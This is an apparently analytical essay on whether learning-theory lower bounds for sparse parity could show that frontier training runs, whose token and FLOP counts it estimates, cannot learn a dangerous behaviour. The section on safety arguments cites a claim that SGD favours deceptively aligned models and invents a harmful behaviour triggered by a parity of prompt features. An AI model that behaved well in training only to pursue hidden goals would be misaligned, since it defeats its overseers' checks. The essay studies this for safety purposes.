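# Putting the sizes of frontier training runs into superpolynomial lower bounds on learning

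## What a lower bound on learning says, and how safety arguments use it

Computational learning theory studies how much data and computation a machine needs to learn a function from examples. Some of its results are lower bounds, which are proofs that every method of a stated kind needs at least a given amount of data, queries or computation. Some of the best known are for parity functions, whose output depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain input bits equal 1. With some qualifications, these bounds apply to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters and computes each change from a batch of examples.

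Such results are useful for AI safety because if gradient training cannot acquire a certain function, a trained model does not contain it, and nobody has to search the model for it. But the theorems describe what happens as a problem grows without limit, whereas a training run has a finite size. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the training of today's large models as simple update rules that run for millions of steps, over billions of parameters and trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One can calculate whether these numbers are large or small compared with a given lower bound.

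### Sparse parity with five bits

A k-sparse parity is a rule for labelling inputs of n bits using k secretly chosen positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find the positions from labelled inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) use this set-up in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, with uniformly random inputs and a hidden set drawn at random from all binom(n,k) possible sets of k positions. They write the bits as +1 and −1, which makes the label a product but doesn't change the problem.

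With n = 5 and k = 2 there are ten possible pairs. Suppose the hidden pair is {2,4}. A learner who keeps a list of the ten and crosses off every pair that contradicts an example can finish in three steps:

| Input (bits 1 to 5) | Label | Pairs that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 1 | {1,2}, {1,5}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,5}, {4,5} |
| 11000 | 1 | {1,5}, {2,3}, {2,4} |
| 11010 | 0 | {2,4} |

(This was a slightly lucky draw. Three yes-or-no labels can tell apart at most eight candidates, so three examples cannot always be enough for ten.)

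Now suppose the learner instead guesses a pair of positions and checks how often the parity of those two bits matches the label. Let the guess be {2,3}, which has one of the two positions right. The prediction is the parity of bits 2 and 3, and the label is the parity of bits 2 and 4. Bit 2 appears in both and cancels, so the prediction is correct exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal. This happens for 16 of the 32 possible inputs, which is no better than chance. The guess {1,5}, with both positions wrong, is correct when bits 1, 2, 4 and 5 contain an even number of 1s, which also happens for 16 inputs. Bit 2 on its own does no better. Only {2,4} beats chance, and it is correct for all 32 inputs.

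The same cancellation happens for any n and k. Comparing a guess with the truth cancels the positions they share and leaves the parity of the positions that are in only one of the two sets. A parity over at least one random bit is odd exactly half the time, so a guess with nine of ten hidden positions right scores the same as a guess with none right. Barak and colleagues note that a learner who guesses a set cannot use correlations to find out which of its positions are correct, or even how many, unless the whole set is correct.

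### Few examples, many queries

A small number of random examples is usually enough to identify a parity. Each example rules out any particular wrong set with probability one half, so after m examples the expected number of wrong sets remaining is about binom(n,k)/2^m. This falls below one once m passes the base-2 logarithm of binom(n,k), which is of order k log n. For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 candidate sets. After 44 examples, the expected number of wrong sets remaining is about one, and after ten more it is about 0.001.

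The learner doesn't have to go through the whole list, either. Each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns that record which positions are in the hidden set, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. Vaintrob's *The subset parity learning problem*, a post written for AI safety researchers, puts the requirement at about 2n examples and a running time at most cubic in n. For n = 100, that is 200 examples and about a million elementary steps, a trivial amount of computation. Parity is hard only for learners that work in a particular way, and the lower bound depends on specifying that way exactly.

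The definition comes from Kearns (1998), *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. Kearns wanted to characterise learners that can cope with wrong labels, and singled out those that rely on the statistical properties of large samples rather than the peculiarities of individual examples. Such a learner submits statistical queries and never sees an example. Each query consists of a function of a labelled example and an allowed error τ, called the tolerance. The source of the replies, called an oracle, returns some number within τ of the function's true average over the data. In the five-bit case, a learner might ask how often the label equals the parity of bits 2 and 3. The true average is 0.5, so with τ = 0.1 the oracle may return anything from 0.4 to 0.6. It may return 0.5 to every question of this form until the learner asks about bits 2 and 4.

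Gaussian elimination is not a statistical query method, because it needs the individual equations, and a modest number of wrong labels ruins it. Nobody knows an efficient method for learning parities with noisy labels. Reyzin's survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), reports a wide belief that none exists, and cryptographers have built schemes on variants of the problem. That belief is a conjecture, but the lower bound for statistical queries is a theorem and, as Kearns points out, rests on no unproven assumption about complexity.

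Kearns proved it for the class of all parities on n bits, with no limit on k. The proof shows that, for any fixed query, the variance of the true answer across hidden parities is at most 1/2^(n+2). For n = 100 the standard deviation is below 5 × 10^−16, so the true answer is practically the same number for nearly every parity, and an oracle that always returns that number reveals almost nothing about the hidden parity. The learner therefore needs a number of queries exponential in n, although on the order of n examples would determine the parity.

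For k-sparse parities the count is smaller. Barak and colleagues state that a learner who makes T queries of tolerance τ must satisfy T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k), because any one query has a noticeable correlation with only about 1/τ² of the candidates. (Ω means "at least a constant times".) The tolerance appears in the bound because estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² random examples. A learner can therefore make fewer queries if they are more precise, but each one then needs more examples.

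At least one form of gradient training comes close to the n^k bound. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) presents a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component and needs n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. In that setting, each example counts as n queries, one for each input coordinate, so the total is n^k queries, up to the same factors.

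### What the notation leaves open

The usual statements of these results use the notation that Knuth (1976) set out for computer scientists in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*. A function g(n) is O(f(n)) if it is at most a constant times f(n) for all large n. It is Ω(f(n)) if it is at least a positive constant times f(n) for all large n, meaning that there are positive constants c and n₀ such that g(n) ≥ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀ (University of Toronto course notes). The term o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. A function is superpolynomial if it eventually grows faster than n^k for every fixed k.

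A theorem that learning takes Ω(n^k) queries guarantees that some constant c and some starting size n₀ exist, but doesn't give their values. If learning took a single query for every n below a billion and n^k queries from there on, the theorem would still be true, with a larger n₀. The asymptotic statement alone therefore implies nothing about one training run, which takes place at one value of n. Theorists use the notation deliberately to leave out such details, but a safety argument needs them.

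An o(1) in an exponent makes the numerical value of a bound at least as uncertain. Suppose a bound has the form n^(k(1−o(1))), with n = 1,000 and k = 10. The theorem allows the o(1) to be negligible already at that size, which makes the bound about 10^30, or still to equal one half, which makes it 10^15.

"Superpolynomial" is also weaker than it sounds. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log log n) is superpolynomial, yet it stays below n^5 until n passes four billion. For any fixed k, n^k is a polynomial, so sparse parity becomes superpolynomially hard only along a sequence of problems in which k grows with n, whereas a particular task has one fixed n and one fixed k. The hardness result for decision trees that Reyzin describes uses such a sequence. A tree with about n nodes can encode a parity of log n bits, so the number of hard functions reaches n^(c log n) for some constant c.

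A proof often contains more than its one-line summary. Reyzin states the basic lower bound explicitly. The learner must make at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, where d, the statistical query dimension, is the largest number of functions in the class that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. Different parities are completely uncorrelated on random inputs, so d is binom(n,k) for k-sparse parities. With n = 100, k = 10 and τ = 0.01, the learner needs at least about 870 million queries. With τ = 0.0001, the bound drops to about 87,000, although each query then takes about ten thousand times as many examples to answer. For the five-bit case with τ = 0.1, the bound is negative, so the theorem still holds but rules nothing out.

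### The safety argument in four steps

Safety arguments turn to lower bounds because of a dispute about what SGD tends to produce. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* considers models that behave well in training only because this serves some other goal of theirs. It starts from the claim that a random model that does well on the training objective is likely to be deceptive in this way. Anyone who expects SGD to produce something else must therefore name a property of SGD that systematically favours the alternatives, and the essay concludes that SGD in fact favours deception. A lower bound would put certain functions out of SGD's reach, rather than make SGD favour one kind of model over another.

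Written out, the argument goes as follows.

1. The dangerous behaviour requires the model to compute a function from a hard class.
2. SGD is subject to the lower bound for that class.
3. The training run was smaller than the bound.
4. Therefore the model did not learn the behaviour.

The argument's form is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises. As an invented example of premise 1, suppose a prompt may have any of a hundred features, and a model would do harm exactly when an odd number of ten particular ones are present. To behave this way, the model must compute a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits. Real behaviours have no given n (here 100) or k (here 10), and choosing these numbers is a separate problem. Premise 1 also does not concern what a network can represent. Vaintrob shows that a small network can compute any parity by chaining together two-bit parities, each of which is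 easy to build. If someone had set the weights by hand, the network would have the behaviour, and no lower bound on learning would apply.

Premise 2 needs support, though it is often taken for granted. Some work favours it. Barak and colleagues describe gradient descent as essentially a statistical query method when its gradients are not accurate enough, and *LLM-ERM* (2025) derives lower bounds on the number of training steps for a coordinate-by-coordinate version of SGD on batches. But Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *On the universality of deep learning* that SGD on a suitable network can learn in polynomial time anything learnable in polynomial time, including parities. Whether a real training run resembles the first case or the second depends on details such as batch size and numerical precision.

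Premise 3 is the one that needs numbers, because it compares the size of a training run with a lower bound. Calling the bound superpolynomial does not give it a value, and Ω(n^k) has no definite value until someone specifies n, k, the tolerance and the constant. Every training run is smaller than a superpolynomial function at some values of n and may well be larger at others, so the growth rate alone cannot establish premise 3 for a particular run. A run larger than the bound does not show that the model learned the behaviour, only that this theorem does not rule it out.

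### Parity in the alignment literature

Most writers who have introduced parity to alignment researchers have been more careful than the four-step argument. *The subset parity learning problem* presents the result as a game in which one player hides a subset of the n positions and the other commits to an architecture and a training procedure. Vaintrob's argument, which he offers as intuition rather than proof, divides each gradient update into 2^n components, one for each subset. For the great majority of hidden subsets, the component that points towards the truth is smaller by a factor of about the square root of 2^n, while the noise from random sampling shrinks only polynomially. For n = 100 the factor is about 10^15, which makes the signal too small to detect above the noise. He also explains the result by saying that training can't learn a parity incrementally, because no simpler function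 gets part of the way there.

Vaintrob concludes that if training real language models involves problems like parity, the algorithms they learn are probably not optimal in a Bayesian sense. He explicitly denies that the theorem limits what a language model can do in mathematics. A model that has read many mathematical texts might work out the hidden subset from examples by reasoning, without any gradient update on those examples. This seriously qualifies the four-step argument, because step 4, even where it holds, is only about what training on labelled examples puts into the weights, and a capable model may be able to compute at run time what it never learned in training.

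Vaintrob notes in a footnote to the post that it is not obvious that modern machine learning has to solve parity problems on n-bit inputs with 2^n very large. This doubt about premise 1 is justified, and the condition on 2^n also bears on premise 3. There are about a million subsets at n = 20, far fewer than the trillions of tokens in a training run, but about 10^30 at n = 100. The post does not give a value of n for any real task. It does not need one for its own purpose, but a safety argument would.

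Alignment writers have also extended the idea from parities to pseudorandom functions, which a short program can compute but no efficient test can tell from random ones. They conjecture that the training loss, as a function of the weights, oscillates so sharply around weights that encode such a function that any gradient method gets stuck or wanders for an exponentially long time, or perhaps only a superpolynomially long one. There is no proof, and the difference between the two times is large. At n = 100, the exponential 2^n is about 10^30, while the superpolynomial n^(log n), with the logarithm to base 2, is about 2 × 10^13. The same discussions sometimes attribute the hardness of parity to the number of examples it requires. The 44 examples above show that this is wrong, and the mistake would lead one to compare the wrong bound with the size of a dataset.

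The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists impossibility results among the things that learning theory can offer alignment. In its new research questions, it also asks for guarantees covering agents that "can actually run on frontier-scale hardware", so that alignment proofs apply to real systems. Many proofs now apply only to idealisations such as Solomonoff inductors, which are predictors that no computer can implement. AISI poses the concrete problem of finding a computable preference for simple hypotheses under which one can calculate optimal plans, and the cost of learning, in time polynomial in the length of a description. This is an upper bound rather than a lower one, but it raises the same difficulty, because a polynomial of degree ten would satisfy the wording and still allow 10^30 steps for a description of 1,000 bits.

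## The sizes of current training runs

A lower bound of 10^30 steps is far beyond any training run so far, while a bound of 10^15 steps is far below the large runs. Comparing other bounds with training runs requires the number of tokens a model trains on, written D, and the amount of arithmetic in the run, written F. F is measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers publish enough to work out both figures for some models, but outsiders have to estimate them for the largest ones.

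### Tokens

The most detailed recent account is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on a model of the same name. Microsoft AI trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of code, web pages, books and papers in the main training phase, called pre-training, and then on another 3.55 trillion from the same corpus, with more weight on science and mathematics. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for an open model from the company Arcee. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. It trained its next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on 45 trillion tokens of multimodal data. Even small models are now trained on about 10 trillion tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 10.5 trillion for a model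 with 8.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

These figures count tokens processed, including repeats. Microsoft's model was trained on its mathematical texts about five times on average and on its code about twice, while nearly half of the available web text and most of the multilingual text went unused. Adding up the distinct tokens it could have been trained on from each source gives at most about 17 trillion. A bound on the number of fresh examples should be compared with 17 trillion, and a bound on computation with 30 trillion.

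The companies with the largest models disclose much less. Their EU filings follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), in which the highest size band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports this band. Kieran Maynard, who compared these filings on a personal blog, found Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark in the same band, along with an open model of only three billion parameters. The filings therefore give only a minimum for the amount of training text.

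A reasonable range for an undisclosed run is 10^13 to 10^14 tokens. The lower end is the minimum given in the EU filings, and the published counts already reach 4.5 × 10^13. The upper end is a judgement. A developer with a corpus similar to Microsoft's, which holds 29.2 trillion distinct tokens, would need between three and four passes over it to reach 10^14. That is plausible, since Microsoft allowed up to eight passes over any one dataset.

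### From tokens to FLOP

The usual rule for compute is F ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters that process each token. The 6 is the number of operations for one weight and one token. On the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the computer multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, for two operations. The backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each weight, takes two such multiply-and-add steps, for four more operations. One step sends the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other computes the gradient for the weight itself.

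For most of the models above, N is much smaller than the full parameter count. They are mixture-of-experts models, which hold most of their weights in separate blocks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for any one token. With D at 30 trillion, the rule gives

6 × (3.47 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

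The extra 3.55 trillion tokens raise this to about 7.0 × 10^24.

The rule leaves out some computation, but too little to matter next to the other uncertainties here. In the attention layers, the model also compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Given the layer sizes that Microsoft publishes, this adds roughly 8% in pre-training. Updating the weights after each batch adds less than a millionth.

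The same calculation works for other models whose developers publish N and D. The last column gives the largest batch size, b, in tokens per weight update.

| Model | N | D | 6ND (FLOP) | b (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 94.4 million |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 | 134 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 75.5 million |
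| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 134 million |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 8.4 million |

All five runs come in below 10^25 FLOP. The models with well-documented training are not the ones with the most compute.

### Estimates for the largest runs

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of training runs. In September 2026 it listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fifty times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

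This is an outside estimate, and such estimates vary in quality. Where a developer gives the parameter count and dataset size, Epoch AI can work from those, as above. Otherwise it may use the number of chips and how long they ran. For example, Microsoft's 8,192 chips each have a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and reach about 20% of that in practice. Together they perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so training on 30 trillion tokens takes about two and a half weeks of uninterrupted running. Without either kind of information, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* grades its entries accordingly. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one to within 10, and a "speculative" one to within 30.

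Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the largest run is probably bigger by now. Vladimir Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest pre-training run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov infers this figure from the available hardware and guesses that the run produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. No developer has disclosed such a figure. Nesov also assumes 1.3 trillion active parameters, which by the 6ND rule implies about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens. If that is right, the largest run slightly exceeds the range of 10^13 to 10^14 tokens.

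Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth means doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute increases tenfold in about 17 months, so any comparison between a lower bound and "current" training runs goes out of date.

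The trend may not last, though. Part of the growth has come from longer runs. Their length has grown 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects it to level off around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. If nothing replaced this contribution, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Compute also doesn't rise with every release. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI put more effort into later training stages on a smaller model.

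F = 10^26 FLOP is a convenient reference value, which is large for a training run but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above this level. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one.

Dividing F by six gives the query budget, ND. It counts one gradient evaluation for each active parameter on each token, much as the count for sign-based SGD on sparse parities treats each example as n queries. For the reference run,

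ND ≈ 10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25.

Such a run would train a model with about 1.7 trillion active parameters if it used 10^13 tokens, or about 170 billion if it used 10^14. The query budget is the same in both cases, so one can use it without knowing how a developer divided compute between parameters and data. The budget is about 8 × 10^25 for Grok 4 and about 2 × 10^26 for Nesov's larger run.

### Batches and number formats

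Several of the large runs average their gradients over batches of around 10^8 tokens. MAI-Thinking-1 received about 224,000 updates in pre-training, at 134 million tokens per batch. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a fixed batch of 100.6 million tokens, which works out to about 447,000 updates. Smaller models can receive far more updates from less data. The 8.6-billion-parameter model in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* received 3.5 million, most of them from batches of 2.1 million tokens.

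A batch of 10^8 tokens contains fewer than 10^8 independent examples, because tokens from the same document are related. Microsoft's batches consist of about 8,200 sequences of 16,384 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert also processes only a share of the batch. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) calculates this share, for an even load, as the number of experts each token uses divided by the number available. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 8 of its 512 experts for each token, so each expert processes about 1.6% of the batch, or 2.1 million tokens.

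The precision of a gradient also depends on how the computer rounds it. The formats in common use differ in how many significant bits they keep:

- FP8 has two versions, E4M3 with 4 significant bits and E5M2 with 3. Rounding can change a number by up to about 6% and 12% respectively.
- BF16 has 8 significant bits and a rounding error of up to 0.4%.
- FP32 has 24 significant bits and a rounding error of up to about 6 parts in 100 million.

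Microsoft AI uses E4M3 for most matrix products on the forward pass and E5M2 to send the error signal back through the layers. It computes the weight gradients in BF16 and adds them up in FP32. FP32 matters for the sum because a running total in BF16 can lose small contributions. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 repeatedly still gives 1.

Stochastic rounding is another way to keep small contributions. It would round 1.001 up to 1.008 about one time in eight and down to 1 otherwise, so the average is correct. Microsoft applies it when converting gradients from a higher-precision format to a lower one. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek applies it to expert-weight gradients, which its chips exchange in BF16 and then sum in FP32. The precision left after these steps affects whether the statistical query theorems apply to a run.

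### Stored state and reinforcement learning

Some lower bounds concern a learner's memory, which for a training run is the information carried from one update to the next. Microsoft trains with AdamW, a variant of SGD that keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. The weight and both averages are in FP32, so each parameter takes 96 bits. Inactive experts need storage too, so the total for all 962 billion parameters is about 9 × 10^13 bits, or 11.5 terabytes. DeepSeek and Arcee mainly use Muon, which keeps only one running average and would take 64 bits per parameter in FP32.

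After pre-training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, called an episode. Developers have published few figures for the number of episodes. Microsoft AI packs short episodes together into 7,040 sequences per update, with a limit of 12,000 episodes, and describes runs of thousands of updates. Every thousand updates therefore use between 7 million and 12 million episodes, and a run of one thousand to ten thousand updates uses roughly 10^7 to 10^8. The number of different tasks is much smaller because the model attempts each selected task 128 times.

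An episode can contain up to 128,000 tokens of the model's output but gets only one overall score. If a model could learn some behaviour only from these scores, it would have 10^7 to 10^8 labels to learn from, about a million times fewer than the pre-training tokens. Other developers may well run more episodes than Microsoft did.

The calculations from here on use the following values.

| Quantity | Value | Uncertainty | Basis |
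|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, D | 10^13 to 10^14 | Perhaps 1.7 × 10^14 for the largest run | Inference from published counts of 10.5 to 45 trillion |
| Reference compute, F | 10^26 FLOP | None (chosen value) | A large but not exceptional run |
| Largest known run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | At best a factor of 3 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Largest run of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Speculative | Outside estimate, Nesov |
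| Growth in compute | 5 times a year | 4 to 6 times | Outside estimate, Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Query budget, ND | 1.7 × 10^25 | Up to 2 × 10^26 for the largest run | F/6 |
| Batch size, b | 10^8 tokens | 75 to 134 million in the larger documented runs | Published |
| Gradient formats | BF16 (8 bits), summed in FP32 (24 bits) | FP8 (3 or 4 bits) in earlier steps | Published |
| Training state | 96 bits per parameter | 64 with Muon in FP32 | Calculated from published formats |
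| Reinforcement-learning episodes | 10^7 to 10^8 per run | Possibly more elsewhere | Calculated from Microsoft AI's batch sizes |

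## From the query bound to tokens and FLOP for sparse parities

Comparing a training run with the statistical query bound for k-sparse parities means comparing binom(n,k), the number of possible hidden sets, with the query budget ND, which is 1.7 × 10^25 for the reference run. If binom(n,k) is larger and the bound applies to the run, the bound implies that the run cannot learn the parity. Otherwise, the bound does not rule out learning it. This test relies on an exact counting argument and two approximations.

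### How many parities one query can test

When bits and labels are again written as +1 and −1, a parity is a product of bits. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they agree on half the inputs. Any two different parities have correlation 0, because of the same cancellation as in the five-bit example.

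A learner doesn't have to ask about one parity at a time. Consider a function of five bits that returns the product of bits 1 and 3 when bits 3 and 4 are equal, and the product of bits 2 and 3 when they differ. Written as a formula, it is

½(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ − x₂x₄).

The function has correlation ½ with the parities of the pairs {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3}, −½ with that of {2,4}, and 0 with those of the other six pairs. A query about this function tests four pairs at once, but the signal from each is half as strong as in a query about a single pair.

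This trade-off holds for every query. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, by Parseval's identity. The parities are uncorrelated with each other, so one can picture them as perpendicular axes and the function as an arrow of length at most 1 whose coordinates are the correlations. In the example, the four squared correlations are ¼ each and add up to exactly 1. Each parity with a correlation of size τ or more adds at least τ² to the sum, so there can be at most 1/τ² such parities. Blum, Furst and colleagues, in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, used this count to limit the output of an algorithm that searches for large correlations. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it as the intuition for why parities are hard for statistical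 query learners.

Now suppose that the oracle answers 0, "no correlation", to every query. The rules allow this answer for every hidden set whose correlation with the query is no larger than τ. Each answer therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and after q queries at least binom(n,k) − q/τ² remain. The learner must finally produce a function that has some correlation with the hidden parity, say τ or more. One function can do this for at most 1/τ² candidates, so it fails for some remaining candidate unless

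q ≥ τ²·binom(n,k) − 1.

For n = 100, k = 10 and τ = 0.01, this comes to about 1.7 billion queries.

The argument so far covers queries about the correlation of the label with a function of the input. General queries can use the label in any way, but they give the learner nothing extra when the input distribution is known. Bshouty and Feldman found the proof, and Reyzin includes it. Since the label y has only two values, any query is the sum of a function of the input and y times another function of the input. The learner can compute the average of the first term without asking, because the inputs are uniformly random. The average of the second term is a correlation, and its function also has values between −1 and 1, so the argument already covers it.

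### Published forms of the bound

In 1994, Blum and colleagues extended Kearns's theorem from parities to any class of functions, with a bound that depends on d, the number of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class. If d is superpolynomial, so is the number of queries needed. Conversely, they proved that if d is polynomial, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class at least slightly better than chance.

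Their proof was long. In 2009, Szörényi's *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* replaced it with a few lines based on the oracle that always answers 0. Suppose *a* functions in the class each have correlation at least τ with a query. Their sum has correlation at least *a*τ with the query. But the sum of *a* nearly uncorrelated functions has size only about √*a*, just as a random walk of *a* steps ends about √*a* steps from its start. So *a*τ is at most about √*a*, and *a* is at most about 1/τ². The exact result, in the form Reyzin's survey gives, is that learning takes at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. The factor of one half comes from treating positive and negative correlations separately. For parities, which are exactly uncorrelated, Parseval's identity handles both together, so the factor disappears.

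Theorists often set τ to d^(−1/3), which balances the number of queries against their precision. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) quotes a bound by Yang at this tolerance and derives another. For n = 100 and k = 10, d is 1.7 × 10^13 and τ is about 0.00004.

| Form | Minimum number of queries | Value for n = 100, k = 10 |
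|---|---|---|
| Yang | d^(1/3)/2 − 1 | 12,900 |
| Szörényi | (dτ² − 1)/2 | 12,900 |
| Parseval's identity, for parities only | dτ² − 1 | 25,900 |
| Feldman and colleagues | 2d^(1/3) − 1 | 51,700 |

The forms agree to within a factor of four, and no proof can improve on them by much. Szörényi describes a learner that sorts the d functions into d^(1/3) groups and queries the rescaled sum of each group. One of these sums has a correlation of about d^(−1/3) with the target. So d^(1/3) queries are enough, up to a constant factor, if the learner may query any function whose average square is at most 1.

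Barak and colleagues write the bound for sparse parities as Ω(n^k). The calculations here instead use binom(n,k), the bound the counting argument gives, which is roughly k! times smaller.

### From tolerance to batch size

A training run estimates each average from a batch of b examples instead of querying an oracle. The average of b independent numbers between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/√b, which suggests setting τ ≈ 1/√b. A batch of 10^8 examples then corresponds to a tolerance of 0.0001. This step is heuristic because the theorem allows the oracle to choose errors that hide the answer, whereas sampling errors are random.

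The choice of 1/√b also describes the typical error rather than the largest one. Reyzin gives the number of examples needed to keep every answer within τ, which grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. For 1.7 × 10^12 queries and a 1% chance that any answer falls outside the tolerance, the standard inequality gives about 67/τ² examples. The largest errors among a trillion averages from one batch are therefore about eight times the typical error, a factor that the simple version of the test omits.

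### Parameters times tokens

Next we need to count the queries in a training step. Suppose the model outputs a number p and the loss is half the squared difference between p and the label y. The gradient for one parameter is then the average of (p − y)g, where g is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. This equals the average of pg minus the average of yg. Only the second average depends on the labels. It is the correlation between the label and g, so it is a statistical query. Zhao derives the same split and notes that g may need rescaling to lie between −1 and 1. The rescaling changes the signal and the sampling error by the same factor.

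A gradient step therefore makes N queries, one for each active parameter. A run on D examples in batches of b takes D/b steps and makes ND/b queries. With τ² = 1/b, the bound requires about binom(n,k)/b queries. The batch size appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

ND ≥ binom(n,k), or F ≥ 6·binom(n,k).

For example, the reference run could have 1.7 × 10^12 active parameters, 10^13 tokens and batches of 10^8 tokens. It would take 100,000 steps and make 1.7 × 10^17 queries with a tolerance of 0.0001. For n = 100 and k = 29, there are 1.2 × 10^25 candidates, so the bound requires 1.2 × 10^17 queries at that tolerance, slightly fewer than the run makes. If the batches were ten times larger, the run would make a tenth as many queries, but each could test ten times as many candidates.

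Multiplying parameters by examples has a precedent. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* counts the queries of its sign-based SGD as neurons times inputs times examples. Neurons times inputs is the number of weights the method trains, so the query count is ND for a small network. The paper's comparison of earlier methods shows how examples trade against parameters. Ordinary SGD, as analyzed by Barak and colleagues, uses about n^(k+1) examples, for n^(k+2) queries. A method by Suzuki and colleagues needs only on the order of n examples, but the number of neurons is exponential in n and training takes exponentially many steps.

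A theorem due to Yang yields the product without an adversarial oracle. In Yang's model, each query draws its own fresh examples and returns their average. Reyzin states the result as a lower bound of Ω(d) on the total number of examples across all queries. Feldman and colleagues report it as Ω(d/log d), which for d near 10^25 could be about 58 times smaller, and prove a much weaker Ω(√d) by a simpler method. If each of the N gradient components drew its own examples, a run would use ND examples, and Yang's theorem would give the test directly, up to a constant and perhaps the logarithm. In actual training, however, all N components share the same batch.

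### The size of the gradient signal

Comparing signal with noise gives the same product. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies how much the gradient depends on the target function. It proves that if the model's weights are fixed and the target is picked at random from a class of uncorrelated functions, the variance of the exact gradient is at most G²/|H|. Here |H| is the number of functions in the class, and G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the vector of g values. The theorem covers the squared loss and some common classification losses, and it holds for any architecture.

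The proof considers each component of the gradient separately. Only the average of yg depends on the target, and this average is the correlation between the target and g. By the same inequality on sums of squared correlations, the squared correlation, averaged over all possible targets, is at most the average of g² divided by |H|. For sparse parities, |H| is binom(n,k), so the part of a gradient component that depends on the hidden set has a typical size of at most binom(n,k)^(−1/2), relative to g. For n = 100 and k = 10, this is 2.4 × 10^−7.

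For a batch of 10^8 examples, the sampling noise in the same component is about 10^−4 relative to g, about 400 times larger than the signal. Averaging over all D examples reduces the noise to about 1/√D, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter is D/binom(n,k). If the noise is independent across parameters, the squared ratios for N parameters sum to ND/binom(n,k). The signal becomes detectable when this sum reaches about 1, which is again the condition ND ≥ binom(n,k).

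In the example, the ratio for the reference run is about 10^12, so the signal is easy to detect in principle, even though it can't be detected in any single component of any single batch. For k = 30, the ratio is 0.57. The calculation assumes fixed weights, but training changes them at every step.

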